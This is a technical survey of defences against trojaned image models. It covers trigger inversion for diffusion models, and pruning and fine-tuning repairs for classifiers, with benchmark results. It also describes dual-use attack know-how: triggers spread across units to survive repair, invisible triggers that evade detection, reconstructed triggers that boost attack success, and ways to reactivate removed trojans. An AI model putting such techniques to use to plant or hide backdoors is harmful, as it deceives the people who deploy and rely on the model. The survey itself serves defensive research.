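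This ranking suggests that inversion is the better starting point for a network as large as Stable Diffusion. A reference set would also be hard to assemble, because training hundreds of text-to-image models takes far more compute than training hundreds of small classifiers. A defender could quickly make many trojaned copies of one base model with EvilEdit, but a detector trained on those copies might recognise only EvilEdit's trojans.

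### Why a generator needs a different search

Neural Cleanse doesn't work on a diffusion model because there are no labels to search. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) points out that the usual tests for a trojan don't work either, because without labels or a known target picture, you can't calculate a success rate or compare a set of masks.

They avoided the problem by considering only triggers in the starting noise, such as BadDiffusion's eyeglasses. Clean starting noise averages zero at every position. Adding a fixed trigger r moves the average to r. For the attack to work, the denoiser must have learned to respond to this shift and turn it into the target picture over many steps. A defender who doesn't know the target can still look for a shift that produces such a response.

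Several groups have since built inversion methods for noise triggers. These methods are clear examples of adapted transfer, with a new objective and a new test for a trojan. Almost all the experiments described here used generators that take no prompt, many of which produced images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

### Reconstructing a noise trigger

Elijah searches for a pattern τ that minimises

‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

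ε is random noise, T is the step at which denoising starts, M is the denoiser's prediction of the noise, and E is the average over many random draws. With clean noise, the predictions average out to zero. With the trigger present, An and colleagues expect the average to shift by a fixed fraction of the trigger, λ, which they set to 0.5 for the most common kind of model. If the trigger raises one position by 2 and leaves the rest alone, the average prediction should be 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The search uses only one denoising step, so the model doesn't have to generate any pictures.

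But the right fraction depends on the attack. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calculated that at this step it should be about 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff, so 0.5 fits neither.

TERD cancels out the unknown fraction. Mo and colleagues showed that in all three main noise attacks, the trojaned denoiser's prediction differs from the true noise by some multiple of the trigger. The attacker chooses the multiple, which can vary with the step, but it doesn't depend on the random noise. Two different draws, ε₁ and ε₂, should therefore lead to the same error, and subtracting one error from the other should leave nothing. TERD minimises

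‖[F(x_t(ε₁, r), t) − ε₁] − [F(x_t(ε₂, r), t) − ε₂]‖ − μ‖r‖

F is the denoiser's prediction, and x_t(ε, r) is a noisy picture that contains the candidate trigger r. The last term, with weight μ, favors larger triggers. Without it, the search could return all zeros, which would give the defender no information about the trigger.

To calculate x_t, the defender would need the target picture, which only the attacker knows. TERD deals with this in two stages:

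1. **Estimate the trigger.** Use only the noisiest 1% of steps, where hardly anything of the target remains, and put random noise in its place. Mo and colleagues prove that the choice of picture matters less and less as the noise increases. This stage takes 3,000 updates.
2. **Refine it.** Generate a picture from the current trigger in 10 denoising steps and use that as the target. This stage also checks the errors at the nearly noise-free end of the process. It takes 1,000 updates.

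Both stages were necessary. With the first alone, TERD classified only a third of clean models as clean, and with the second alone, it missed about a fifth of the trojaned ones. The full search took 11 to 25 minutes per model, while training one from scratch took 30 to 54 hours. TERD's reconstructed triggers were closer to the real ones than Elijah's. For TrojDiff, the distance was 4.3 with TERD and 22.6 with Elijah, and for BadDiffusion it was 20.7 and 32.9.

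Elijah examines only the start of denoising. A trojaned model removes the trigger from the picture gradually, so PureDiffusion uses the later steps as well. Its first version had a single loss, and its analysis covered only BadDiffusion. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, February 2025) presents a successor that covers all three attacks and has two losses. The first is used to find a trigger that causes the expected shift at many steps. This requires the defender to know how much of the trigger disappears at each step, and Truong and Le give three ways to work this out, depending on how much information is available. The second loss compares two runs that start from different noise but have the same trigger. In a trojaned model, both runs move toward the same picture and should shift in similar ways.

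Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, pay less attention to the individual steps and more to the finished pictures. A working trigger should make them much less varied than usual. Their search adds a candidate trigger to many draws of noise, generates a picture from each, and turns the pictures into vectors Z with a pre-trained image encoder. It then minimises

1 − (average cosine similarity of all pairs Z_i, Z_j) + λ · (entropy penalty)

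This helps when the target is a whole category, as in one version of TrojDiff that produces a different horse each time. The pixels vary, but the encoder gives similar vectors to pictures of the same kind of thing, so the search can still detect that they are all horses.

The method uses an entropy penalty because clean diffusion models have natural trojans too. Jiang and colleagues found that some patterns make even a clean model produce nearly identical pictures, but those pictures are usually meaningless to a person, such as random noise or solid black. Entropy measures how varied the pixel values are. It is very high for noise and almost zero for a black picture, so the penalty applies to pictures with entropy above 8.5 or below 0.1. The method therefore assumes that the attacker wants a recognisable picture, which seems reasonable.

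As with classifiers, the reconstructed trigger can work better than the original. Truong and Le warn that an attacker could exploit this. In their tests, replacing the original trigger with a reconstructed one raised the attack success rate of existing trojans to nearly 100% and cut the required training time by a factor of up to 20.

### Deciding whether the model has a trojan

An inversion method always returns some pattern, even from a clean model, so the defender has to decide whether the pattern is evidence of a trojan.

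| Method | What the defender examines | Sign of a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | Pictures generated with the reconstructed trigger | They are alike and not noisy |
| TERD | The reconstructed trigger | It is clearly different from zero |
| Diff-Cleanse | Pictures generated with the reconstructed trigger | At least half are very similar to each other |
| PureDiffusion | The trigger and the pictures | The trigger is unlike normal noise, and the pictures are alike |

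Elijah calculates the average distance between pairs of pictures and a measure of how noisy each picture is. It measures noisiness because clean models were never trained on shifted noise and tend to produce poor pictures from it. If the defender has examples of models trojaned by some other attack, they can train a classifier to combine the two measurements. Otherwise, the defender sets a threshold for each measurement that would wrongly flag, say, 5% of clean models.

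TERD measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of triggered and clean noise. If the trigger doesn't change the spread of the noise, the divergence at each position is r²/2. TERD takes the average and variance of these values over all positions. A trigger that covers the whole picture gives a high average, and a small patch gives a high variance. For a clean model, the search should end near zero, so both numbers should be low.

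Mo and colleagues also use the reconstructed trigger to check individual inputs. They calculate whether the starting noise is more likely to come from the clean distribution or the triggered one. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, this means checking whether the noise is closer to zero or to r.

This can work very well when the trigger is strong. Suppose the defender knows r exactly and its length ‖r‖ is 10. Clean noise is then closer to r than to zero only if it lies more than 5 standard deviations in the direction of r, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If the trigger is ten times weaker, the boundary is at half a standard deviation, and the filter would reject about 31% of clean noise and miss the same share of triggered noise.

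All four groups report high detection accuracy. An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 trojaned models, with at least 98% accuracy for every attack. Jiang and colleagues had nearly 100% accuracy on 177 clean and 196 trojaned models. In the main tests by Mo and colleagues, TERD made no mistakes on either models or individual inputs. A detector trained on models that produce 32-by-32-pixel pictures also worked perfectly on models that generate celebrity faces. Truong and Le describe their detection as nearly perfect.

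The methods often did much worse when other groups tested them. Mo and colleagues found that Elijah recognised only 52% of the models with BadDiffusion trojans. In their tests with TrojDiff, Elijah flagged every model, including all the clean ones. They say that Elijah's reconstructed triggers sometimes produced very poor pictures, so examining the pictures did not help. The training examples may also have been too narrow, because they covered only one BadDiffusion trigger and target. Jiang and colleagues also found Elijah ineffective in their experiments.

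Truong and Le found that both Elijah and TERD had trouble with complicated triggers and with models trained on little poisoned data, although Mo and colleagues had reported perfect detection with as little as 2% of the data poisoned. The difficulty of the trigger therefore seems to matter a great deal, and near-perfect scores mainly show that a method works on the triggers its designers chose.

Mo and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about TERD and makes the trigger fainter. With TrojDiff, detection got worse when the trigger had a tenth of its normal strength, as expected from the calculation above. But the trojaned model also became much worse at ordinary pictures, because clean and triggered noise were so similar that the model confused them. Mo and colleagues conclude that a user would notice this. So one simple way of hiding the trigger fails, but an attacker could instead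 optimise the trigger to look like ordinary noise, which Truong and Le say could get past TERD.

### Removing the trojan with the reconstructed trigger

TERD and PureDiffusion stop at detection, while Diff-Cleanse goes on to prune the model. Elijah retrains the model so that the reconstructed trigger has no effect. It keeps a frozen copy of the suspicious denoiser, M₀, and adjusts the working copy, M, to minimise

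E‖M(ε + τ) − M₀(ε)‖ + E‖M(ε) − M₀(ε)‖ + L

The first part teaches the model to treat noise with the trigger as if the trigger weren't there. The frozen copy prevents the model from satisfying the loss by changing its response to clean noise to match the trojaned one. The middle part keeps the model's response to clean noise the same, and L is the ordinary training loss for diffusion models.

Without the ordinary loss L, 20 updates were enough to disable the attacker's trigger. But when An and colleagues ran the inversion again, they found a different trigger that still produced the target picture. Adding L solved this and protected picture quality. Computing L requires training pictures. An and colleagues used either 10% of the original clean data or the same number of pictures generated by the trojaned model, which a classifier couldn't generate. Both worked equally well.

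In their tests, this reduced the attack success rate by 96% to 100% and raised the FID by only 3% on average. They also tried an adaptive attack that included Elijah's removal loss in the trojan's training, so that the trojan would survive the repair. The two aims contradict each other, so the model never learned the trojan.

In a more independent test, Lin and colleagues ran Elijah on four noise attacks and measured the error between the trojaned model's output and the target picture. A successful repair should raise this error a lot and leave the FID about the same.

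| Attack | Error before Elijah | Change in error | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.02 | +0.34 | +0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.03 | +0.13 | +1.53 |
| TrojDiff | 0.07 | +0.04 | +11.65 |
| Invisible trigger | 0.095 | 0.00 | −39.26 |

Elijah worked well on BadDiffusion. The error rose to about the same level as when Lin and colleagues changed the sampler, which had mostly disabled the trojan. Elijah had a smaller effect on VillanDiffusion and only a slight effect on TrojDiff, where picture quality also clearly declined. This seems to conflict with the complete removal of TrojDiff that An and colleagues reported, but they counted an attack as successful only if the output was very close to the target. A modest increase in the error could therefore reduce that success rate to zero.

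Elijah clearly failed on the attack in the last row, which comes from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) and optimises the trigger to be hard to see in the noise. Elijah didn't change the trojan's output at all. It did improve the FID, which had been very poor at 58.2, so the retraining improved the model's ordinary pictures but left the trojan in place. Elijah probably reconstructed the wrong trigger. The repair only trains the model to ignore the pattern that the search found, so it is unlikely to remove the trojan if that pattern affects the model differently from the real trigger.

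In the same benchmark, TERD correctly identified every clean and every triggered input for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. However, Mo and colleagues designed TERD for these three attacks, and Lin and colleagues didn't include the invisible trigger in that test.

### Why words are harder to reconstruct than noise

In text-to-image models, the trigger is usually in the prompt. Mo and colleagues leave text triggers aside because they think defenders can easily stop them by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the inputs. Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason. This is too optimistic, because BadT2I and EvilEdit leave the text encoder unchanged, so cleaning it wouldn't remove them, and a trigger like "beautiful cat" would look ordinary to anyone inspecting prompts.

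The inversion methods for noise all improve a candidate trigger by small adjustments, such as making one position in the noise slightly brighter and checking whether the loss has gone down. Words can't be adjusted this way, because there is nothing halfway between "beautiful" and "cool". The alternative is to try phrases one by one, which takes too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces gives 2.5 billion possible pairs, and trying each pair once at one picture per second would take about 80 years. Some triggers are whole sentences, which would take even longer to find this way.

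A defender could instead adjust the vectors that represent words, since these vary continuously and words do not. But a suitable vector can make even a clean generator draw almost anything, and one form of personalisation relies on this. Finding a vector that produces a particular picture is therefore weak evidence of a trojan, and the vector may not correspond to any real word.

It is also unclear what the search should look for. Noise has no meaning, so a clean model should not turn a fixed pattern in it into a particular picture, and any such response is suspicious. But a prompt is supposed to change the picture. Diff-Cleanse's test for similar pictures could in principle be applied to prompts, and might catch a trojan that always produces the same cat. It might also flag the title of a famous painting, which should produce similar pictures every time. It would probably miss a trojan that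 swaps dogs for cats, because the cats and their surroundings would still vary.

The TrojAI teams extended trigger inversion from images to text classifiers and later to large language models, but Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about language models. They say the number of possible inputs, together with subtle triggers such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Prompts for image generators are usually much shorter than conversations, so the search is smaller, but a picture takes longer to generate than a few words and is harder to check automatically.

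Some detectors for text-to-image models, including T2IShield, GrainPS and NDDL, identify a trigger word. But they pick it out of a prompt that already contains it, so they choose among only a few words. GrainPS could perhaps go further, because it can check a pair of words without generating a picture. A defender could run it on a long list of common adjectives and nouns before releasing a model. That might reveal a trigger like "beautiful cat", but it would miss any trigger that wasn't on the list, such as an invented word or an invisible character.

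## How do fine-tuning and pruning remove a trojan from a classifier?

Fine-tuning and pruning require only the suspicious network and some clean data, whereas trigger inversion can repair a network only if its search finds something that behaves like the real trigger.

### Why training on clean data may leave the trojan in place

When Gu and colleagues retrained part of their trojaned network on clean Swedish signs, the trojan got weaker but didn't go away. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, give a reason. The units that carry a trojan are often dormant on clean inputs, which means they output zero. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. For a unit with activation a = φ(w · a_prev + b), the gradient is

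∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a · φ′(w · a_prev + b) · a_prev

In the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, φ is ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative number, so its slope φ′ is also zero there. If a unit responds only to a yellow sticker, the sum inside the brackets is negative for every clean picture. The gradient is therefore zero for all of these pictures, and the unit's weights stay as the attacker left them.

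Fine-tuning can also fail to remove a trojan because the network already classifies clean images well, which leaves little error for the training to correct. This affects even the units that clean images activate. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger was a faint image over the whole picture (the Blend attack). After 100 passes through 2,500 clean images, the attack success rate had fallen from 97.7% to 82.2%. As a result of the low error, the gradients were tiny for all 512 units in the last convolutional layer, whether or not they were closely related to the trojan.

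A defender can force larger changes by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Wu and Wang (2021) tested this in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, using 500 clean images and six attacks. At the lower of two rates, the average ASR fell from 98% to 12%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points. At double that rate, the ASR fell to 3% and clean accuracy fell by 7 points. Fine-tuning at a high enough learning rate can erase these trojans, but it also erases useful features that the network can't relearn well from 500 images.

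### Fine-pruning

If the trojan sits in units that clean data leaves dormant, the defender can look for those units and delete them. Fine-pruning does this in four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer. (A unit here is a whole channel, which applies one filter across the picture.)
2. Remove the least active unit, then the next least active, and so on, checking the accuracy on clean images each time.
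3. Stop when the accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount, such as 4 percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and pruning on three trojaned networks. One recognised faces and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the same person. Another recognised spoken digits, and a certain background noise made it output the next digit up. The third recognised traffic signs and mislabelled any sign with a Post-it on it, though not as one particular sign.

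Pruning first removed units that no input activated, which had no effect. It then removed units that only the trigger activated, and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply, but only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units were gone. Finally, it removed units needed to classify clean inputs, and accuracy began to fall. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see the ASR drop, so they have to keep pruning until accuracy falls. When accuracy was allowed to fall by up to 4 percentage points, pruning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

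Liu and colleagues then considered an attacker who expects pruning. They built a second version of each trojan that used the same units as the network's normal function. The other units were decoys that stayed dormant on all inputs, so pruning removed them first and left the trojan intact. In the face recogniser, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning lowered the ASR. But clean images activate the shared units, so those units have nonzero gradients and fine-tuning can change them. This is why fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning.

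| Network | Units that carry the trojan | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly its own | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared with normal function | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Mostly its own | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Shared with normal function | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly its own | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
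| Traffic signs | Shared with normal function | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The attack success rates for traffic signs are still high partly because any mistake on a sign with a Post-it counts as a success for the attacker, including mistakes that the note causes by covering the sign.

Contrary to this explanation, fine-tuning alone completely removed the face trojan even when the trojan had its own units, whose weights should not have changed. Fine-tuning still changes the rest of the network, and those changes may have been enough to drown out the trojan's signal.

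These results are from 2018, and fine-pruning has done less well in some later tests. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) report in *Neural Attention Distillation* that it left an average ASR of 67.0% on a small network with few units in its last convolutional layer, compared with 37.4% for fine-tuning alone. They suspect that normal and trojan functions overlapped too much in those few units for pruning to separate them.

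Zhu and colleagues measured the two steps separately. Against the Blend trojan, pruning alone reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 81.3% and left the ASR at 99.3%, so it had not removed the trojan's units. Yet fine-tuning the pruned network reduced the ASR to 8.3%, compared with 82.2% for fine-tuning alone. Perhaps pruning helped by damaging the network, which gave the fine-tuning errors to correct. But pruning first gave a worse result against a trojan whose poisoned images had correct labels, where fine-pruning left an ASR of 78.7% and fine-tuning alone left 10.8%.

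### Looking for sensitive units instead of dormant ones

Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) chooses which units to prune by how much harm they do when their weights and biases are changed. Suppose a trojan unit's weighted inputs add up to 0.5 on a clean picture, and its bias is −0.6. The total is −0.1, so the unit outputs zero. If its weights become 40% larger and its bias 40% smaller, the total is 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, and the unit is active without any trigger.

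Wu and Wang searched for the changes of this kind that caused the most errors on clean images. With these changes, trojaned networks made more errors than an untampered one, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target label, because the changes activated the trojan without its trigger.

To find the responsible units, ANP gives each one a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. It then solves

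min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

L is the classification loss on the clean images, and w and b are the network's weights and biases. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying all of a unit's weights, or its bias, by that unit's number. The first part keeps the masked network accurate. The second part adjusts the masks to reduce the harm from δ and ξ, the most harmful changes to the weights and biases, each limited to 40%. The constant α balances the two aims, and Wu and Wang set it to 0.2. Finally, the defender deletes every unit whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, without fine-tuning.

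ANP needs little data because it has few numbers to learn. The ResNet-18 network in these tests has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 units. With 500 clean images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ANP reduced the ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the sixth. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Against Blend, ANP deleted 233 units, about 5% of the total.

The size of the disturbance matters, because ordinary units also cause errors if the changes are harmful enough. When Wu and Wang searched for the worst changes in ten steps instead of one, the ASR for Blend after pruning rose from 0.5% to 31.3%. Since a defender doesn't know the real trojan's ASR, they suggest choosing the settings on a trojan the defender has planted. Chou and colleagues also tried pruning their diffusion model with ANP.

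### Making fine-tuning more effective

Other methods keep all the units but change how the network trains on clean data. *Neural attention distillation* adds a teacher. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the trojaned network on clean data, then trains the original to classify the same data while imitating the copy's internal responses. The two networks are compared through maps of where in the picture their units respond. For a layer whose channels have activations F_i, the map is

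A(F) = Σ_i |F_i|²

Squaring gives the strongest activations more weight. These attention maps are unrelated to cross-attention, which links words to places in a picture. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus β times the difference between the two networks' maps, after scaling each map to length 1.

Li and colleagues used 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Across six attacks, the average ASR fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. The student usually had a much lower ASR than its teacher, and fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 37.4%. However, they chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

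I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, trains the network to resist the worst possible trigger:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) · Σ_i L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

Here θ is the network's weights, x_i and y_i are the n clean images and their labels, and δ is a pattern of limited size C added to every image. The inner search looks for the pattern that causes the most errors, and the outer one changes the weights so that the pattern stops working. Neural Cleanse also looks for a trigger and can then train against it, but it needs a separate search for each label. I-BAU looks for a pattern that causes errors toward any label, so its search doesn't depend on which label the attacker chose or how many labels have trojans.

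Simply alternating between the two searches gave erratic results. The worst pattern depends on the weights, so it shifts whenever they change. If H is the average loss in the formula above, I-BAU takes account of the shift by using the gradient

∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first part is the direct effect of the weights on the loss. The second is their indirect effect through the pattern, which I-BAU approximates because the exact value would take too long to compute.

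Zeng and colleagues gave I-BAU 5,000 clean images by default, but they also tested smaller sets on one CIFAR-10 trojan. With 500 images, the ASR fell from nearly 100% to 5.2% and accuracy fell from 84.9% to 80.1%. With 100 images, the ASR fell to 4.0% and accuracy to 76.9%, while Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.9% with the same images. On a network with seven triggers for seven of its ten labels, I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy dropped by 8.5 points. Neural Cleanse found no trigger in that network because most labels were targets.

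Zhu and colleagues' own method, FT-SAM, changes where the training program measures the gradient. They had found that the units most affected by a trigger tend to have the largest weights. FT-SAM therefore solves

min over w of max over ‖T_w⁻¹ ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

T_w is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so the disturbance ε can change large weights more than small ones. At each step, the program estimates which disturbance within the limit ρ would most increase the loss on clean data. It then calculates the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original weights. The disturbed network makes errors even when the original makes hardly any, which avoids the problem of tiny gradients. After this training, the large weights had shrunk and no small group of units stood out as before.

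Zhu and colleagues normally used 5% of the training data, but 1% worked nearly as well. With 500 images, FT-SAM reduced the Blend trojan's attack success rate (ASR) to 3.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 88.0%. FT-SAM also lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 90.8%.

### The methods under the same conditions

Each method did very well in its designers' tests, but those tests used different networks, attacks and amounts of data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) provides a common framework for comparing methods, with 11,492 pairings of an attack and a defence on four datasets and four kinds of network. Zhu and colleagues used the default settings from an earlier version. They poisoned 10% of the training data in most of the attacks, and gave every method in the next table 5% of the training data. The table's figures are averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200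 classes.

| Method | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.7% | 91.2% | 89.6% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.8% | 91.8% | 41.8% | 55.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 21.7% | 92.1% | 21.0% | 48.2% |
| Neural attention distillation | 23.7% | 91.5% | 25.0% | 49.1% |
| ANP | 30.1% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 42.3% |
| I-BAU | 5.7% | 88.2% | 60.5% | 52.4% |
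| FT-SAM | 2.5% | 92.1% | 1.2% | 52.2% |

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR below 2% for three of the ten trojans but left it above 80% for three others. After ANP, a trojan triggered by faint stripes still had an ASR of 97.2%, although Wu and Wang had reported 0.3% for the same type of attack. Zhu and colleagues think the best pruning threshold varies between attacks. They also suggest that I-BAU failed on Tiny ImageNet because larger images make its search harder.

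FT-SAM was clearly the best, but its designers ran these tests, and they set ρ to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more independent comparison. It tests 12 existing attacks against 17 defences, nine of which try to remove the trojan by pruning or fine-tuning. It also introduces Grond, a new attack for an attacker who controls the training. The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after five of the nine repairs, as an average over the 12 existing attacks and separately for Grond.

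| Method | Clean data | ASR, 12 existing attacks | ASR, Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 42.7% | 94.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 5% | 56.3% | 99.7% |
| ANP | 1% | 15.8% | 94.0% |
| I-BAU | 1% | 28.4% | 93.9% |
| FT-SAM | 1% | 5.4% | 80.1% |

FT-SAM again performed best, with an ASR below 25% for every existing attack. I-BAU left an ASR of 76.0% for BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, whereas Zhu and colleagues had measured 4.5%. The smaller amount of clean data may explain the difference.

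FT-SAM was less reliable on larger pictures. When Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it against eight of the existing attacks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced the ASR to below 3% for five of them but left it at 76.0%, 83.4% and 98.9% for the other three.

### When no units stand out

The results for Grond show that these methods all work best when a trojan depends on a few prominent units with unusually large weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing each unit's activations with and without the trigger, which a defender couldn't do. For ten of the existing attacks, deleting the units whose activations changed the most removed the trojan with little loss of accuracy.

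Grond's trojan is spread over many units, few of which stand out. Deleting the most affected units lowered accuracy on clean images too, because those units were also necessary for the network's normal function. To confirm that the spreading made the trojan hard to remove, Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a version without the spreading. After FT-SAM on one type of network, that version's ASR was 2.4%, compared with 92.0% for the full attack.

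In 2018, Liu and colleagues made trojans that shared units with the network's normal function, and fine-tuning could still weaken them. But with the Grond attack, even the strongest fine-tuning method left most of the trojan's effect intact. Someone who downloads a model can't rule out such an attack, because its publisher may have controlled the training. Trigger inversion wouldn't have helped much either, since Neural Cleanse flagged only 5 of 20 networks with this trojan.

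### Removed trojans can come back

A low ASR after repair doesn't prove that the trojan is gone. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, took repaired networks with a low ASR and retrained them briefly on about 1,000 images. Depending on the attack, one to ten of these images contained the trigger and had the attacker's label. They retrained a network that had never had a trojan the same way, to make sure that so few images couldn't plant one.

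The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. "Exact purification" means fine-tuning on correctly labeled images that contain the real trigger, which requires knowing the trigger.

| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a trojan | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
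| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |

For the Blend attack, a single triggered image raised the ASR of the network repaired with I-BAU from 5.8% to 100%, but raised that of the clean network only from 0.9% to 8.1%. The repaired networks must therefore have kept part of the trojan. If a user later fine-tuned such a network on data that included a few poisoned images, the apparently removed trojan could return.

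An attacker may be able to reactivate the trojan without retraining the victim's repaired network. Min and colleagues did this by making small changes to triggered images, which raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average. They calculated the changes using a retrained copy of the repaired network. Changes designed for one repair method also worked to some extent on networks repaired with another, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

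To find out why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the trojaned network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and at t = 0 it is the trojaned one. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR was above 20% soon after the trojaned network's share passed half. With exact purification, the ASR stayed low until that share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs change the weights just enough to switch the trojan off, so a little retraining can switch it on again.

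Their remedy, *path-aware minimisation* (PAM), pushes the weights further away. It minimises

L(f(W + ρ · W_d / ‖W_d‖)), where W_d = W₀ − W

W is the weights of the network being repaired, and W_d is the direction from W back to the trojaned network's weights. Before each update, PAM takes a step of length ρ in that direction and calculates the gradient there. The trojan is stronger at that point, so training continues to weaken the trojan even after it has stopped working at W. FT-SAM also calculates the gradient away from the current weights, but it steps towards the highest loss on clean data instead of towards the trojaned weights.

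In the same tests on CIFAR-10, PAM had an average ASR of 2.2% after repair and 4.6% after the brief retraining, with about 2 points less clean accuracy than the trojaned network. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after retraining was 7.5% on average and 14.3% for the worst attack. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but they report that the value matters little above 0.3. They suggest that a defender choose ρ by watching clean accuracy.

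PAM also needs triggered images with correct labels, which it gets by reconstructing the trigger with BTI-DBF. It may therefore fail on a trojan whose trigger BTI-DBF can't find. BTI-DBF detected only 3 of the 20 Grond networks when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it.

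## Do fine-tuning and pruning clean an image generator?

Fine-tuning and pruning don't use class labels, so a defender can run them on an image generator almost unchanged. When researchers tried this on trojaned diffusion models, the trojan usually kept working, or it stopped only after the model had become bad at generating normal images. Repair methods redesigned for generators have worked much better, but the defender first has to know the trigger or reconstruct it.

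### Fine-tuning on clean data

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* reports a test of fine-tuning with far more data than defenders usually have. The trojaned model generated 32-by-32-pixel pictures without a prompt, and its trigger was a faint pattern in the starting noise. The researchers fine-tuned it for five passes through all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, whereas defenders in the classifier tests typically had 500 to 2,500. The researchers then generated 10,000 pictures from triggered noise and measured an average squared error of 0.007 between them and the attacker's target. By comparison, Chou and colleagues measured 0.24 between an untampered model's pictures and a hat that both groups used as a target. The fine-tuned model was therefore still producing pictures very close to the attacker's target.

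The best evidence on a text-to-image model comes from SemBD, the attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Its trigger is a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user words it. The researchers planted the trojan in Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 11 descriptions of the scene, and it worked on all 100 new descriptions written by GPT-5. They then fine-tuned the trojaned model on unrelated clean pictures, once by updating all the weights and once by training a LoRA. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% both times.

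The way cross-attention learns offers a possible explanation. Like EvilEdit, SemBD changes the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. If W is one of these matrices and c is the text vector of a training caption, the output is k = W c and the gradient is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂k) · cᵀ

A simple update with learning rate η therefore changes the output for the trigger by

ΔW · c_trigger = −η · (∂L/∂k) · (cᵀ c_trigger)

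The last factor measures how much the caption's vector overlaps with the trigger's. If the clean pictures have nothing to do with cats and butterflies, the overlap should be small, and the matrix will keep giving nearly the same output for the trigger. Real captions always overlap with the trigger a little, so fine-tuning will still change that output slightly. But a defender who trains on whatever pictures are available is mostly correcting the model's response to other prompts.

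This tested ordinary customisation more than a determined attempt at repair. In classifiers, Wu and Wang removed more of a trojan by doubling the learning rate, but this made the classifiers less accurate. The same might be true of SemBD. Still, many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion only to teach it a new subject or style, and they can't count on that to remove a trojan.

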